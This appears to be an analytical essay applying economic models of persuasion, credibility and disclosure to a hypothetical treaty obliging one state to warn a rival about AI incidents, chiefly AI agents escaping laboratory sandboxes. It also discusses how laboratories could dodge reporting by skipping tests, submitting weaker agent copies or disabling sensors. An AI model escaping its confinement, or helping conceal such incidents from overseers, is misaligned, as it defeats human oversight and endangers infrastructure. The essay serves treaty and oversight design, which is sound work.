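| 0.3 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% | 1.00 |

The low threshold of 0.42 means that silence easily leads B to relax, but B can still be in considerable danger when it does. At the threshold, B loses as much as it would with no agreement, so a negotiator for B should want χ to be far above 0.42.

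A's incentives make the problem worse. Each small lapse gets A more of what it wants until it crosses the threshold, and then it loses everything. A also cannot see B's estimate of χ. If A's leaders believe that B trusts them four times in five, but B's analysts have privately put the figure at seven in ten, A's next alarm will have no effect.

Alarms about rare and serious events are the harder part of a rule to draft, because almost nobody in A should be able to send one without cause. But an alarm, unlike silence, can come with evidence.

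The damage also depends on which nights the leaders interfere. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their model to let credibility vary with the facts, and give the example of an autocrat who is better able to pressure the media when the economy is rich. In the precautions example, interference does damage only on harmless nights, because on dangerous nights the leaders want to do what the rule requires. In the concealment example, it does damage only on dangerous nights. Suppose A follows the rule on every harmless night and on 30 percent of dangerous ones. Its overall record is a respectable 79 percent, but its silence no longer reassures B. The pressure to keep quiet peaks when there is an escape from A's own laboratory, so a good record on drills and trivial incidents is weak evidence that A would disclose an escape.

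These sudden drops also occur beyond the two examples. Lipnowski and colleagues proved that if a sender cares only about the receiver's action, such a drop occurs at some prior and some level of credibility, unless revealing the truth would get the sender its favourite response in every state. They also proved that the drop almost never comes at χ = 1, so a small enough doubt about a fully trusted sender does it little harm. When the danger is rare, though, that doubt may have to be less than 1 percent.

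### When the receiver gains from distrust

In both examples B gains nothing from trusting A less, but that changes if B has a middle option. The main example in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* is a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none. Before the report, it thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. It makes the large investment if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good, and doesn't invest if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is bad.

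When the promise is fully credible, the leader orders a blurred report, which gives the right answer three times in four. Good news brings a large investment and bad news still brings a small one, so investment averages 1.5. The firm earns 1/4 on average, the same as it would have earned without the report.

If the leader dictates the bank's answer a third of the time, the blurred report no longer works, because good news would be less than 75 percent reliable. The leader's best reply is to order a completely accurate report. Good news then reaches the firm in every good economy and in a third of bad ones, which makes it 75 percent reliable. The firm invests 2 when it hears good news and nothing otherwise, so investment averages 4/3, and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. If credibility falls any further, the leader can do no better than say nothing, investment drops to 1, and the firm's profit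 returns to 1/4.

So the firm does best when it trusts the bank two times in three. It gains because the bank then reports clearly some bad news that a more trusted bank would have kept vague. The two-action examples have no such vagueness to remove, since A's less favoured report already leaves B certain. The grid example could have some if B were able to isolate one substation first. A state with such partial measures might reasonably let its rival know that it has some doubt about the rival's promise. However, the gain in the bank example appears only when trust is between 2/3 and 3/4, and letting trust fall too low ends all communication.

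### Counting the messages

B may be unable to watch A apply its rule but still able to count the notices that arrive. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study what a receiver can enforce with such a count. In their model, the sender can depart from its announced policy in any way that leaves the overall frequency of each message unchanged.

A used-car dealer might face the same numbers as the prosecutor. Thirty percent of his cars are good, and buyers want one only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. If he could commit to a rule for passing cars, he would pass 60 percent of them, including all the good ones. But an unsold car is worth something to him only if it is good. Without commitment, he can fail all the good cars, pass bad ones in their place, and still pass 60 percent. Buyers expect this, so nothing he says about a car can persuade them to buy it.

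The same numbers can lead to the opposite result for a school that grades its students for employers. The school wants every student hired, but it gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one. Swapping their grades would hurt the school, so checking how many good grades it gives is enough to hold it to its policy.

With two actions and two states, the test is whether

u(danger, B reacts) + u(harmless, B does not) ≥ u(danger, B does not) + u(harmless, B reacts),

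where u is A's payoff. If this holds, A cannot gain by swapping a notice about a real danger for a notice about a harmless event. For larger problems Lin and Liu prove a general version, in which no chain of such swaps may leave the sender better off.

When the sender's payoff does not depend on the facts, the two sides are equal and every policy passes. This is true of both examples, so in principle B could hold A to any rule just by counting. The severity example also passes. A always wants a response slightly above the true severity, but if it marked up every incident, B would notice too many severe ones.

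In the concealment case, however, a small change in A's preferences can break the equality. Suppose A dislikes B taking precautions slightly more when the danger is real, because B's investigators would then find something embarrassing. Under A's best binding rule, B expects 125 notices per 1,000 incidents. A can send all 125 about harmless incidents and hide all 300 dangerous ones, and the total will still match what B expects. B anticipates this and ignores the notices. Counting notices works better against a sender that exaggerates, provided the sender wants precautions somewhat more when the danger is real, perhaps because it would share the blame for a blackout.

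There is some evidence that publishing how often each kind of message is sent changes behaviour. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) discusses a 2002 rule that made American brokerages disclose the distribution of their stock recommendations. According to the studies it cites, "buy" recommendations fell from 60 percent to 42 percent of all recommendations, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. However, brokerages issue many recommendations, and investors could see immediately that 60 percent was a high share.

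### Too few emergencies to count

Serious AI incidents are rarer than stock tips, but Lin and Liu's result assumes an unlimited supply of cases. Their finite-sample version approximates that result only when the sample is large.

Suppose both states know that A should have an average of five dangerous incidents per decade, and that these occur independently. B decides to accuse A of concealment if it gets two notices or fewer in ten years. B would wrongly accuse an honest A 12 percent of the time, and would fail to accuse an A that hid half its incidents 46 percent of the time. Even with a known base rate, B would have waited a decade for a test not much better than a guess. Nobody has a reliable rate for escapes by AI agents, and the rate presumably changes with every generation of models.

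Requiring notices of minor incidents would give B more notices to count, but if B looked only at the total, A could reach it by reporting minor incidents in place of serious ones. B therefore has to count each grade of severity separately, and there will still be only a handful of notices in the most severe grade.

In *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, Jain (2026) shows how counting could work between two parties who deal with each other indefinitely, even if the sender never learns what the receiver did. The receiver divides time into long blocks and gives each message a quota. It follows each message until that message's quota is used up, then responds to any further use of it as if it had heard a different message whose quota is not yet full. If both sides are patient enough, a sender that cares only about the receiver's actions can get as close as it likes to its full commitment payoff.

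This arrangement is terrible for emergencies. With a quota of five alarms per decade and an average of five real dangers, A would face more dangers than it had alarms in 38 percent of decades, and B would disregard a true warning because A had used up its quota. The proportion of true warnings ignored this way becomes negligible in a long enough block, but a single ignored warning about a power grid can still be serious.

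The theoretical result also depends on how strictly equilibrium is defined. Jain allows each side to fall slightly short of its best response. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), whose paper Jain discusses, require exact best responses after every history. They find that when successive states are independent, repetition without feedback does not help a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts. An enforcement scheme that works only under the looser definition is a weak foundation for a treaty.

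### Trust as something to lose

A's concern for its reputation, which the one-night model leaves out, can also be given a number.

In the concealment example, suppose each incident on which B stays calm is worth 1 to A. The rule requires A to report every danger. If B discovers that A hid one, it stops trusting A and stays on guard forever, so A gets nothing from then on. Let δ be A's discount factor, the present value of a payoff of 1 at the next incident, and let d be the chance that B discovers a concealment.

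Tonight's incident is dangerous. Hiding it gains A 1. It also puts at risk the calm that A would have enjoyed on 70 percent of later incidents, which is worth 0.7δ/(1 − δ) today. A reports if

1 ≤ d · 0.7δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.7d).

The discount factor has to be at least 0.59 if B always discovers concealment, and at least about 0.93 if B discovers it one time in ten.

Whether δ reaches those values depends on how often incidents happen. Suppose A's leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, which is a low rate for politicians who may not stay in office. With one incident every five years, δ is 0.59, so reporting is only just worthwhile even if B always finds out about incidents. If B finds out only one time in ten, incidents would have to happen at least every seven or eight months for reporting to be worthwhile. Reputation therefore gives A the least reason to report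 rare catastrophes, which are what a warning rule exists to cover.

The worst incidents are the most tempting to hide. If keeping B calm tonight is worth five times the usual amount, the discount factor A needs to keep following the rule rises from 0.59 to 0.88, assuming B is certain to discover any concealment. A may have followed the rule for years only because no incident had been serious enough to make hiding it worthwhile.

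The same method works for false alarms. By sending one, A gains a precaution worth 1 but risks losing the precautions that honest notices would have brought in 20 percent of later incidents. Trust is worth less to A here than in the concealment case, so deterring a false alarm requires a discount factor of at least 0.83 even if discovery is certain. Exaggeration is therefore harder to deter than concealment when both are equally likely to be discovered. Concealment becomes harder to deter if its chance of discovery is below about 29 percent of that for exaggeration, which may well be the case.

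### What repetition cannot buy

Reputation supports some rules and not others. Best and Quigley study a sender with a long future who faces a new receiver each time, as an online seller faces new customers. They show that a very patient sender can do as well as a fully committed one only if receivers learn the truth afterwards without error and the best rule assigns one definite message to each situation.

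A's favourite rule fails the second condition in both examples. In the precautions case, that rule sends a false alarm on some harmless nights and not on others. A must therefore be equally willing to send one or not on a harmless night, so the trust it loses from each false alarm must offset the precautions it gains, and A would do just as well by never sending one. Under Best and Quigley's general formula, A's average payoff is at most 20 percent precautions in this example and 70 percent calm in the other. Truthful reporting gives the same figures, so repetition pushes A towards the rule that B would have chosen.

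A randomizing device could restore A's advantage, but B would have no reason to sign a treaty that included one. Best and Quigley imagine a seller who shakes a coin in a cup before each sale, peeks at it, and lets the customer lift the cup afterwards. The seller may lie about a bad product only if the coin came up heads, so customers can check whether a lie was allowed. This works if customers also learn the product's quality without error.

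Errors in what receivers learn are more serious for two governments. In another version of the seller example, one product in three is good and customers leave reviews that are right with probability p. To keep the seller honest, customers must ignore him for a while after a sale that ends in a bad review. Because good products sometimes get bad reviews, customers sometimes ignore him after he has sold a good one. His average payoff is (2p − 1)/(3p), which is 1/3 with perfect reviews, 0.30 with reviews that are 90 percent accurate and 0.11 with reviews that are 60 percent accurate.

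AI incidents will produce many such unfair reviews, because the more effectively B responds to a warning, the less evidence remains that it was justified. If A warns B about an escaped agent and B's engineers shut it out in time, nothing happens, and an official in B may well conclude that A raised a false alarm.

Best and Quigley's remedy is an intermediary that collects the reviews and publishes only a rating, good or bad. It tests the seller's record over a long stretch and hides the date of the next test from customers. A bad rating lasts for a fixed period, and an honest seller almost never gets one. The journal version, also called *Persuasion for the long run*, concludes that coarse public summaries can support any communication the sender prefers to one-off cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion, at no cost. An international body could in theory keep such a rating for states. It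 would again need a long record, and B's intelligence services would not confine themselves to reading the rating. (B is also not a new customer each time. A long-lived receiver can reward and punish in ways that Best and Quigley's receivers cannot.)

The calculation of 0.59 and 0.93 also has the weakness that it depends on B carrying out its threat. In the concealment example, if B refuses to believe A, A loses calm worth 0.7 per incident. B loses 0.7 as well, because it goes back to being on guard every night and its loss rises from 0.3 to 1. So after a scandal, both governments would be better off if they agreed to start again.

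*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) makes this objection precise. It looks for arrangements that the two sides would never both want to abandon for another part of the same arrangement. It finds that if their interests conflict at all, the receiver cannot get close to its best outcome in any of them. The arrangements that survive are compromises. For instance, the sender tells the truth and the receiver does not take full advantage of it, or the sender shades the truth and the receiver knowingly acts as if the message were accurate.

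B might be lenient towards an A that reports by not demanding access to the laboratory or not publicising the failure. If B applied the model's version of leniency literally, it would sometimes stay calm after a true warning, which is dangerous when the warning is about a grid failure.

A shorter punishment is easier to believe. If δ is 0.95 and B always discovers concealment, refusing to trust A for two incidents is enough to deter A from concealing. If B discovers concealment only one time in ten, the punishment has to last 28 incidents, and it would harm B too throughout that period.

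### Putting a price on departures

The remaining approach is to assume that A is penalized for a misleading report, without at first asking where the penalty comes from. In *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021), the sender's message is a probability, and the penalty is proportional to the gap between the probabilities the sender states and how often the events happen. For example, the property site Redfin defines a "hot home" as one with a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 homes with that label in one Illinois county and found that 53.1 percent had an accepted offer within that time.

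In the precautions example, their theorem implies that A's best equilibrium uses two messages, "no danger" and "50 percent". Each extra false alarm makes the "50 percent" message less accurate and adds 0.5 to A's total miscalibration. If λ is the penalty per unit of miscalibration, each extra false alarm carries a penalty of 0.5λ. B can therefore act on a "50 percent" notice with probability up to 0.5λ without tempting A to send more. At λ = 2, the penalty for a false alarm equals the value of a precaution to A, so B can act on every notice and A gets the full 40 percent. At λ = 1, B acts on half the notices and A gets 20 percent.

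Under Lipnowski and colleagues' assumptions, a slight fall in credibility can eliminate A's influence, whereas a slight fall in the penalty for misleading B only makes B a little less responsive. Which case applies depends on why B doubts A. A's influence could collapse if B suspects that A's leaders have captured the reporting office, but it would decline gradually if B thinks the office is only under some temptation to mislead.

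With more than two possible states, a sender with a low λ also does better with more extreme claims. Guo and Shmaya mention Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel fewer than 1 percent of bookings. The label is believable because a customer who suffers one cancellation and hears of another has good reason to doubt it. By analogy, a government with little credibility might do better to claim that no AI agent left its laboratories this year than to claim that they are broadly secure, since a single leaked log would be enough to disprove the first claim.

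Guo and Shmaya treat the penalty for misreporting as damage to reputation among customers who can collect data on thousands of products. Two states have few incidents to compare, and no court can fine the one that lies. Reciprocity is the most natural substitute for these penalties. If A also receives B's notices on the same terms, and values them as much as B values A's, A loses twice as much if B discovers a concealment. The required discount factors then fall from 0.59 to 0.42 and from 0.93 to 0.88.

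Domestic law could make it a crime for an official to withhold a required notice. That would deter a deputy who feared prosecution, but it would have less effect on a head of government who controls the prosecutors, and B would know this. Trade or security agreements that lapse if a breach is proven would affect the leaders themselves, but B would lose those agreements too, so it might hesitate to invoke the clause.

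These penalties apply only if somebody finds out that A broke the rule. In the concealment example, raising the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two lowers the required discount factor from 0.93 to 0.74. Doubling the penalty, as reciprocity does, lowers it only to 0.88. A treaty that protects whistle-blowers in A's laboratories, or lets B check the laboratories' logs later, may therefore increase A's credibility more than one that threatens heavier sanctions.

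## How reporting rules change the timing of warnings and the search for danger

Even if B would detect every breach, A can gain by writing a rule that lets it wait. *Beeps* (Ely 2017) studies an employer who can see a worker's inbox and decides when the computer beeps. The employer wants the worker to keep working, but the worker stops to check his email once he thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived.

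### Why a sender might promise a late notice

In this version of the example, an AI agent replaces the email. Agents escape from A's laboratory at random, once every 50 days on average, and stay dangerous after they escape. A learns of each escape immediately. B isolates its grid when it thinks an agent is more than 20 percent likely to be loose. A wants the grid to stay connected for as long as possible, perhaps because A's companies sell services over it.

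If A never reports, the probability that an escape has occurred by day t is 1 − e^(−t/50). It reaches 20 percent on day 11, and B then isolates the grid. If A reports immediately, silence means nothing has escaped, so B stays connected for 50 days on average. A does even better by committing to report exactly 11 days after an escape, which keeps B connected for 61 days on average.

The late notice works because silence still tells B something. If B has heard nothing by day 30, no agent had escaped by day 19. Only the last 11 days are in doubt, and the chance of an escape in any 11 days is 20 percent. B's probability therefore climbs to 20 percent and stays there until a notice arrives. The longest delay that keeps B connected is

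D = −ln(1 − p*)/λ,

where p* is B's action threshold and λ is the average number of escapes per day. Leaving out some notices at random gains A much less. By a formula in the online appendix to Ely's paper, prompt notices for all but a random 5 percent of escapes would add only about two days to the 50.

Like A's best rules for single incidents, the 11-day rule leaves B no better off than if A had never reported. The rule must also bind A, because on the day a notice is due, A would rather postpone it again. Short extensions may be harder to stop than long ones. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds that without commitment, a sender can move the goalposts gradually but not all at once.

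B should assume that A will take all the time a reporting deadline allows. With a two-hour deadline, the chance that an agent is loose when B has heard nothing is 0.17 percent. The right deadline depends on the escape rate λ and B's threshold p*, both of which may change. If escapes came every 5 days, B would tolerate a delay of only about a day. B would tolerate the same delay at the original escape rate if it set its threshold at 2 percent because a grid failure would be catastrophic. A treaty that sets a deadline should therefore allow it to be shortened. The clock should start when the laboratory's systems record the event, since A could otherwise delay its report by taking longer to confirm the event.

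All-clear notices need the same care. Ely extends the model to a danger that comes and goes. If the danger is present more than 20 percent of the time in the long run, A's best policy is to announce the end of each danger immediately and also issue some false all-clears. After an all-clear, B puts the probability of danger at exactly 20 percent, so one all-clear in five is false.

A short delay before a warning can also help its receivers if they might panic. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) studies bank runs and similar crises, in which people who flee cause the collapse they fear. In its two-player example, a player who flees at once gets 1, while a player who stays gets 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. A player who flees late loses an extra c if the bank fails. An immediate announcement that the bank is not doomed doesn't prevent a run, because each player may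 still expect the other to flee.

A run can be prevented by a promise to sound an alert at a set time if, and only if, collapse has become unavoidable given any withdrawals so far. Both players then wait and follow the alert, provided that c is less than g/(1 − g), where g is the chance that the bank could survive any run. If g is 10 percent, c must be below about 0.11. B's banks and utilities might similarly rush to disconnect on a rumour of an escaped agent, and a yes-or-no notice due at a known hour could hold them back, provided the hour was soon.

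### Warning again and again

Concern for its reputation can distort an agency's warnings even when the agency wants people to take the right precautions. In *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (2020), Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang model an agency that receives early information about recurring disasters and warns someone who can prepare for them. The agency's reputation is how accurate that person believes its information to be. The agency wants the person to respond properly today, but also to heed its later warnings.

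They find that an agency discloses everything it knows only when its reputation is between low and high. An agency with a low reputation downplays threats, and does so more as its reputation improves, while one with a high reputation exaggerates them, and does so more as its reputation worsens.

A much simpler case with two incidents shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose 30 percent of incidents are dangerous, and B takes precautions if it thinks the chance of danger is at least 40 percent. A's monitoring either is always right or flags 30 percent of incidents at random, and neither state knows which kind A has. B will therefore act on a truthful warning if it is at least 14 percent confident that the monitoring works. A announces its warning policy, and both states later see whether the incident was dangerous. A wants B's confidence in the monitoring to be at least 14 percent at the next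 incident. B's precautions are only a small burden on A.

| B's confidence in A's monitoring | What A does tonight |
|---|---|
| 11% | Withholds 14% of its warnings |
| 13% | Withholds 66% of its warnings |
| 20% | Tells the truth |
| 40% | Warns about 9% of the incidents its monitoring did not flag |
| 60% | Warns about 4% of the incidents its monitoring did not flag |

When A's confidence rating is 13 percent, B would ignore tonight's warning anyway, so A loses nothing by withholding it. A most often regains credibility after a night with no warning and no danger, and withholding warnings produces more such nights. Because B knows the policy, each of these nights raises A's rating less. But the rating has less far to rise to reach 14 percent than it did at 11, so a smaller increase can be enough. Withholding the warning raises A's chance of being credible next time from 63 to 68 percent.

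Suppose B starts out 60 percent confident in A's monitoring. If A warns only when the monitoring raises a flag, a single false alarm would prove the monitoring worthless. But if A also sometimes warns without a flag, a false alarm might be deliberate, so B's confidence falls only to 14 percent after one. This lowers A's chance of losing its credibility from 17 to 8 percent. The lower B's initial confidence, the more deliberate false alarms A needs for this protection. At 20 percent, A would need so many that B would stop acting on tonight's warning, so A does better to tell the truth.

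These distortions arise because B judges the monitoring by A's warnings. If B could test the monitoring separately, for instance by planting harmless incidents for it to find, A would have less reason to manage its record.

The example of the World Health Organization (WHO) motivated the model. ESMT Berlin's *Controlling the coronavirus is not a medical problem* recounts how the WHO quickly declared the 2009 swine flu a pandemic, countries ended up with surplus vaccine, and critics accused the agency of serving drug companies. It argues that the loss of credibility affected the agency's later messaging. This account illustrates the model more than it tests it. Medical Xpress (2020) mentions Europe's dependence on Guinea's mines as a rival explanation for the WHO's restraint over Ebola. De Véricourt himself wrote that only careful statistical work could confirm or refute the theory.

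B also has to allow for a record that flatters A. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, study online sellers whose honesty score goes up whenever they admit a defect, but goes down only when someone catches a lie. If a seller lies about a share u of defects and buyers detect a share γ of the lies, their updating rule makes the score settle at

(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu).

A state that hid half its incidents and was caught one time in ten would appear to have been honest about 91 percent of its known incidents. Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that, when the score adjusts slowly, the seller's entire gain from managing the score comes from this inflation. Buyers who know γ can correct for the inflation and eliminate the gain. To make the same correction, B would need an estimate of how many concealed incidents it misses, which is hard to get.

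### Why a laboratory might prefer not to know

A duty to report covers only what the reporting party knows, so it can discourage that party from looking for dangers. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) models firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Consumers only partly distrust a silent firm, because it may never have run a test.

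Mandatory disclosure makes testing less attractive because a firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result. A firm that doesn't test also looks better than before, because consumers now assume that a silent firm doesn't know its product's risk, and they expect only average harm. Consumers see every test result, but firms produce fewer of them, including good ones that would have led people to buy safe products. Polinsky and Shavell proved that welfare can be higher under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure, and found no simple condition that determines which is better.

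Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to test a new agent for a flaw that would let it break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. The test costs 1, one agent in ten has the flaw, and finding and fixing it saves the laboratory 20 in later losses. The expected saving is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the test costs, so the laboratory runs it.

Now A and B agree that every such finding triggers a notice, and the laboratory loses 15 from each notice through delays, scrutiny and lost secrets. The test is now worth only 0.1 × (20 − 15) = 0.5, so the laboratory skips it. Out of 100 agents, the laboratory would previously have found ten flawed ones and quietly fixed them. Under the rule it finds none and B receives no notices, though nobody has broken the agreement. If B assumes the laboratory is still testing, it will take the lack of notices to mean that all 100 agents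 are safe.

The rule does most damage to the search for unlikely dangers. Without it, the laboratory tests for any flaw present in at least 5 percent of agents. With it, the figure is 20 percent. (Polinsky and Shavell's firms do not repair their products after a test, so their model leaves out this loss.)

### Following the rule with false data

A laboratory that has to run the test can still tamper with its inputs. It could submit a weaker copy of the agent or switch off a network sensor before a risky experiment. The reporting software would then send no report, even though it was following the rule correctly.

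Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study how to design a test when the tested party can secretly make its product look better than it is. One of their examples is the "defeat device", software that lowers a car's emissions only during testing. In their model, the tested party wants to pass regardless of the product's true quality, and the cost of falsifying rises with the size of the lie.

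The best test sets a stricter standard than the receiver cares about. Products that meet it have the highest chance of passing. For products below it, the chance falls just fast enough that no maker of an unsafe product gains by faking a better result. Makers of safe products that miss the standard do fake results to meet it, and the designer relies on this, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call productive falsification.

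In one of their numerical examples, safety is spread evenly from −3 to 2 and the receiver wants to pass everything above 0. Passing is worth 1, and exaggerating safety by d subtracts γd/(1 + d) from that. The table applies their solution to several values of γ.

| Cost of falsifying, γ | Standard in the test | Safe products that pass | Products just below 0 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
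| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 7% |
| 0 | None works | 0% | 0% |

If failing the test triggers a notice to B, then at γ = 1 the best test raises a false alarm for one safe agent in five and still misses some dangerous ones. The designer accepts both errors because they reduce the incentive to cheat. When falsifying costs nothing, the test is useless, and B has to treat every agent as dangerous. Even the perfectly accurate test in the first row burdens honest laboratories, which must pay to make safe agents look safer than they are.

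Detection helps a great deal, even when cheating carries no penalty. Suppose 300 of 1,000 agents are safe and 700 are dangerous, and B loses as much by accepting a dangerous agent as it gains by accepting a safe one. B can see how much the laboratory falsifies. A test passes 200 safe agents, fails 600 dangerous ones, and returns "unclear" for the remaining 100 of each. An unclear agent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, so B is willing to accept it, and the laboratory gets 400 agents accepted.

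If the laboratory disguises even a few dangerous agents as safe, more than half the unclear group is dangerous, and B rejects all of it. The laboratory's best option is then to disguise 300 dangerous agents, 200 of which get a clear pass along with 200 safe ones. B accepts these 400 agents, the same number as without cheating, so the laboratory gains nothing. Without cheating, B accepts all the safe agents and 100 dangerous ones, which gives it two thirds of the value of perfect information. Perez-Richet and Skreta proved that, with two states of the world, a test with finer grades always secures at least half of that value.

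Here too, B could get fully accurate results by committing in advance, in this case to reject every agent whenever it sees falsification. Both findings assume that B sees the falsification perfectly, which would require far more access than rivals normally grant.

### Keeping laboratories looking

Regulators can require tests that companies would otherwise skip, but only if the regulators have thought of them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would do no harm if a government could regulate testing perfectly. But American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and make mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. An AI laboratory could likewise run every required test and avoid the open-ended search that might turn up something new.

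Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can find out what a firm knows, citing its power to compel testimony under oath. B has no such power over A's laboratories, and A's government may prefer not to know. B could at least insist that A report which tests each laboratory ran, so that a laboratory that skipped tests would no longer benefit from having nothing to report.

Inspections would make it riskier to skip tests or falsify data. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer inspecting an employee whose effort makes breakthroughs more likely and breakdowns less likely. Regular inspections are best if effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Safety work mainly delays breakdowns, so B should ask for inspections at unpredictable times.

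Triggers could instead depend on events that outsiders can see, such as an agent's traffic reaching a foreign network. A laboratory cannot avoid such a trigger by declining to test, and B can tell when A fails to send a notice. However, the notice may come late. If escapes in the earlier example became visible only after 11 days, B would be no better off than under the delay A prefers, and by then B's own engineers might have found the agent. Visible triggers are therefore more useful as a check on internal triggers than as a replacement for them.

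Protecting those who report reduces what they lose by finding a problem. In the sandbox example, the laboratory would test again if confidentiality and leniency cut the loss caused by a notice from 15 to 10. The protection should extend to warnings that turn out to be wrong. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. However, a laboratory that faces no consequences for its flaws may take less care to avoid them.

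Increasing the laboratory's loss from an undetected flaw avoids that problem. The laboratory would also test again if that loss were 25 instead of 20, for instance because it had to pay for more of the damage. Polinsky and Shavell note that a firm liable for all the harm it causes has a reason to disclose even bad news when customers can take precautions. If A had to compensate B for damage to its grid, A would similarly want B to take precautions. But B would have to prove that A's agent caused the damage, and A would hold most of the evidence.

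## Experiments on commitment, silence and automated threats

The models rest on two demanding assumptions, that A sees what it can gain by binding itself and that B discounts each report by the right amount. In laboratory experiments, people's behavior shifts in the direction the theory predicts, but usually not as far, and close to a third of the time senders make no use of a promise even when the experimenter enforces it.

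### Drawing a ball from an urn

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports the most direct test. One ball is drawn at random from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red, correctly or not. The sender is therefore like a state A that always wants precautions, with a red ball standing for a dangerous incident. The receiver starts with a one-third probability that the ball is red, and guessing red is worthwhile once that probability reaches one half.

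The sender first writes a rule, using sliders to set how often each ball colour produces the message "red", the message "blue" or a blank. The receiver sees this rule. The sender then learns the ball's colour and can secretly change what the rule prescribes for it. The final message follows the original rule with a probability that both players know, and otherwise follows the revision. Fréchette and colleagues set this commitment probability at 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half of the treatments (versions of the game), the sender can attach any message to any ball. In the other half, the sender can send a blank but cannot call a blue ball red or a red ball blue, so a colour message proves the ball's colour.

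The 384 participants were New York University undergraduates. Each played one version for 25 rounds, keeping the role of sender or receiver throughout, with changing partners and full feedback after every round. The main results come from the last ten rounds.

Commitment should make messages more informative when the sender can't prove what it says, and less informative when it can. Without proof, a sender who can revise freely will always send "red", so the receiver learns nothing. A fully bound sender should send "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which is just informative enough to persuade the receiver. At 80 percent commitment, the rule should be stricter and allow a false "red" for only three blue balls in eight, because the sender will add more false "red" messages when it gets to revise. Below 50 percent commitment, no rule can persuade the receiver.

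When messages are verifiable, a sender without commitment should reveal everything. A sender holding a red ball will show it, so the receiver takes a blank message to mean blue. A binding promise lets the sender hide information. The best rule is to stay blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and to show "blue" for the rest. A blank is then persuasive, and the receiver learns less than without the promise.

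The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. Zero means the messages were useless to such a receiver, and 1 means they always revealed the colour.

| Commitment probability | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages are proof, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Messages are proof, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
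| No proof, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No proof, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made senders without proof more informative and senders with proof less informative. But the increase was only 68 percent as large as predicted, and the decrease 26 percent.

The comparison between the rows matters more for a state deciding what to ask of a rival. Senders with proof but hardly any commitment conveyed far more information than senders with complete commitment but no proof (0.90 against 0.34). Even at full commitment, where theory predicts no difference, senders with proof conveyed more than twice as much as those without it. These results favour asking for access to logs that A cannot forge over asking for a stronger promise to report, if B had to choose.

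The experiment does not test the sudden collapse that theory predicts when trust falls slightly too low. In this game the collapse should come at 50 percent, but no treatment lies between 20 and 80 percent. People might well lose faith more gradually.

Senders broke their promises when they could. At 80 percent commitment without proof, the rules they announced scored 0.43, but the choices they made after seeing the ball scored 0.02. Receivers expected this. Under full commitment, they were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red when the announced rule made "red" believable if taken at face value than when it did not. Under 20 percent commitment, the difference was only 6 points.

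### Senders who ignore a promise and receivers who react to wording

At 80 percent commitment, when messages could not be verified, 46 percent of the observed strategies were close to the theoretical optimum. Another 30 percent sent "red" for every ball, in both the announced rule and the revision. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, because the sender behaves as though the rule were not binding. When messages were verifiable, 33 percent of strategies reflected the same behavior, but there it meant revealing nearly everything. Commitment blindness therefore explains why senders conveyed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they were not. A model that includes it, along with ordinary mistakes, reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap between the two settings under full commitment.

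It isn't clear why people do this. They may misunderstand the commitment, misjudge the receiver or find the task hard. Complexity may well be part of the reason. Fréchette and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nguyen (2017) in which senders picked from a short menu of ready-made rules, and a large fraction chose well given how receivers behaved. A ministry has lawyers and months to draft a rule, so commitment blindness may be less common among governments than among students using sliders in an experiment.

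The receivers' mistakes are harder to dismiss. The *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* examines a simpler version with two messages and full commitment. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the evidence justified it and 11 percent when it did not. But the word itself also affected their guesses. When the evidence for red was sufficient, they guessed red 62 percent of the time after the message "red" and 38 percent after "blue". When it was insufficient, the figures were 21 and 5 percent. A Bayesian would judge a message only by the rule that produced it, not by its wording. Alarming wording can evidently lead some people to act when they shouldn't, and mild wording can keep people from acting when they should.

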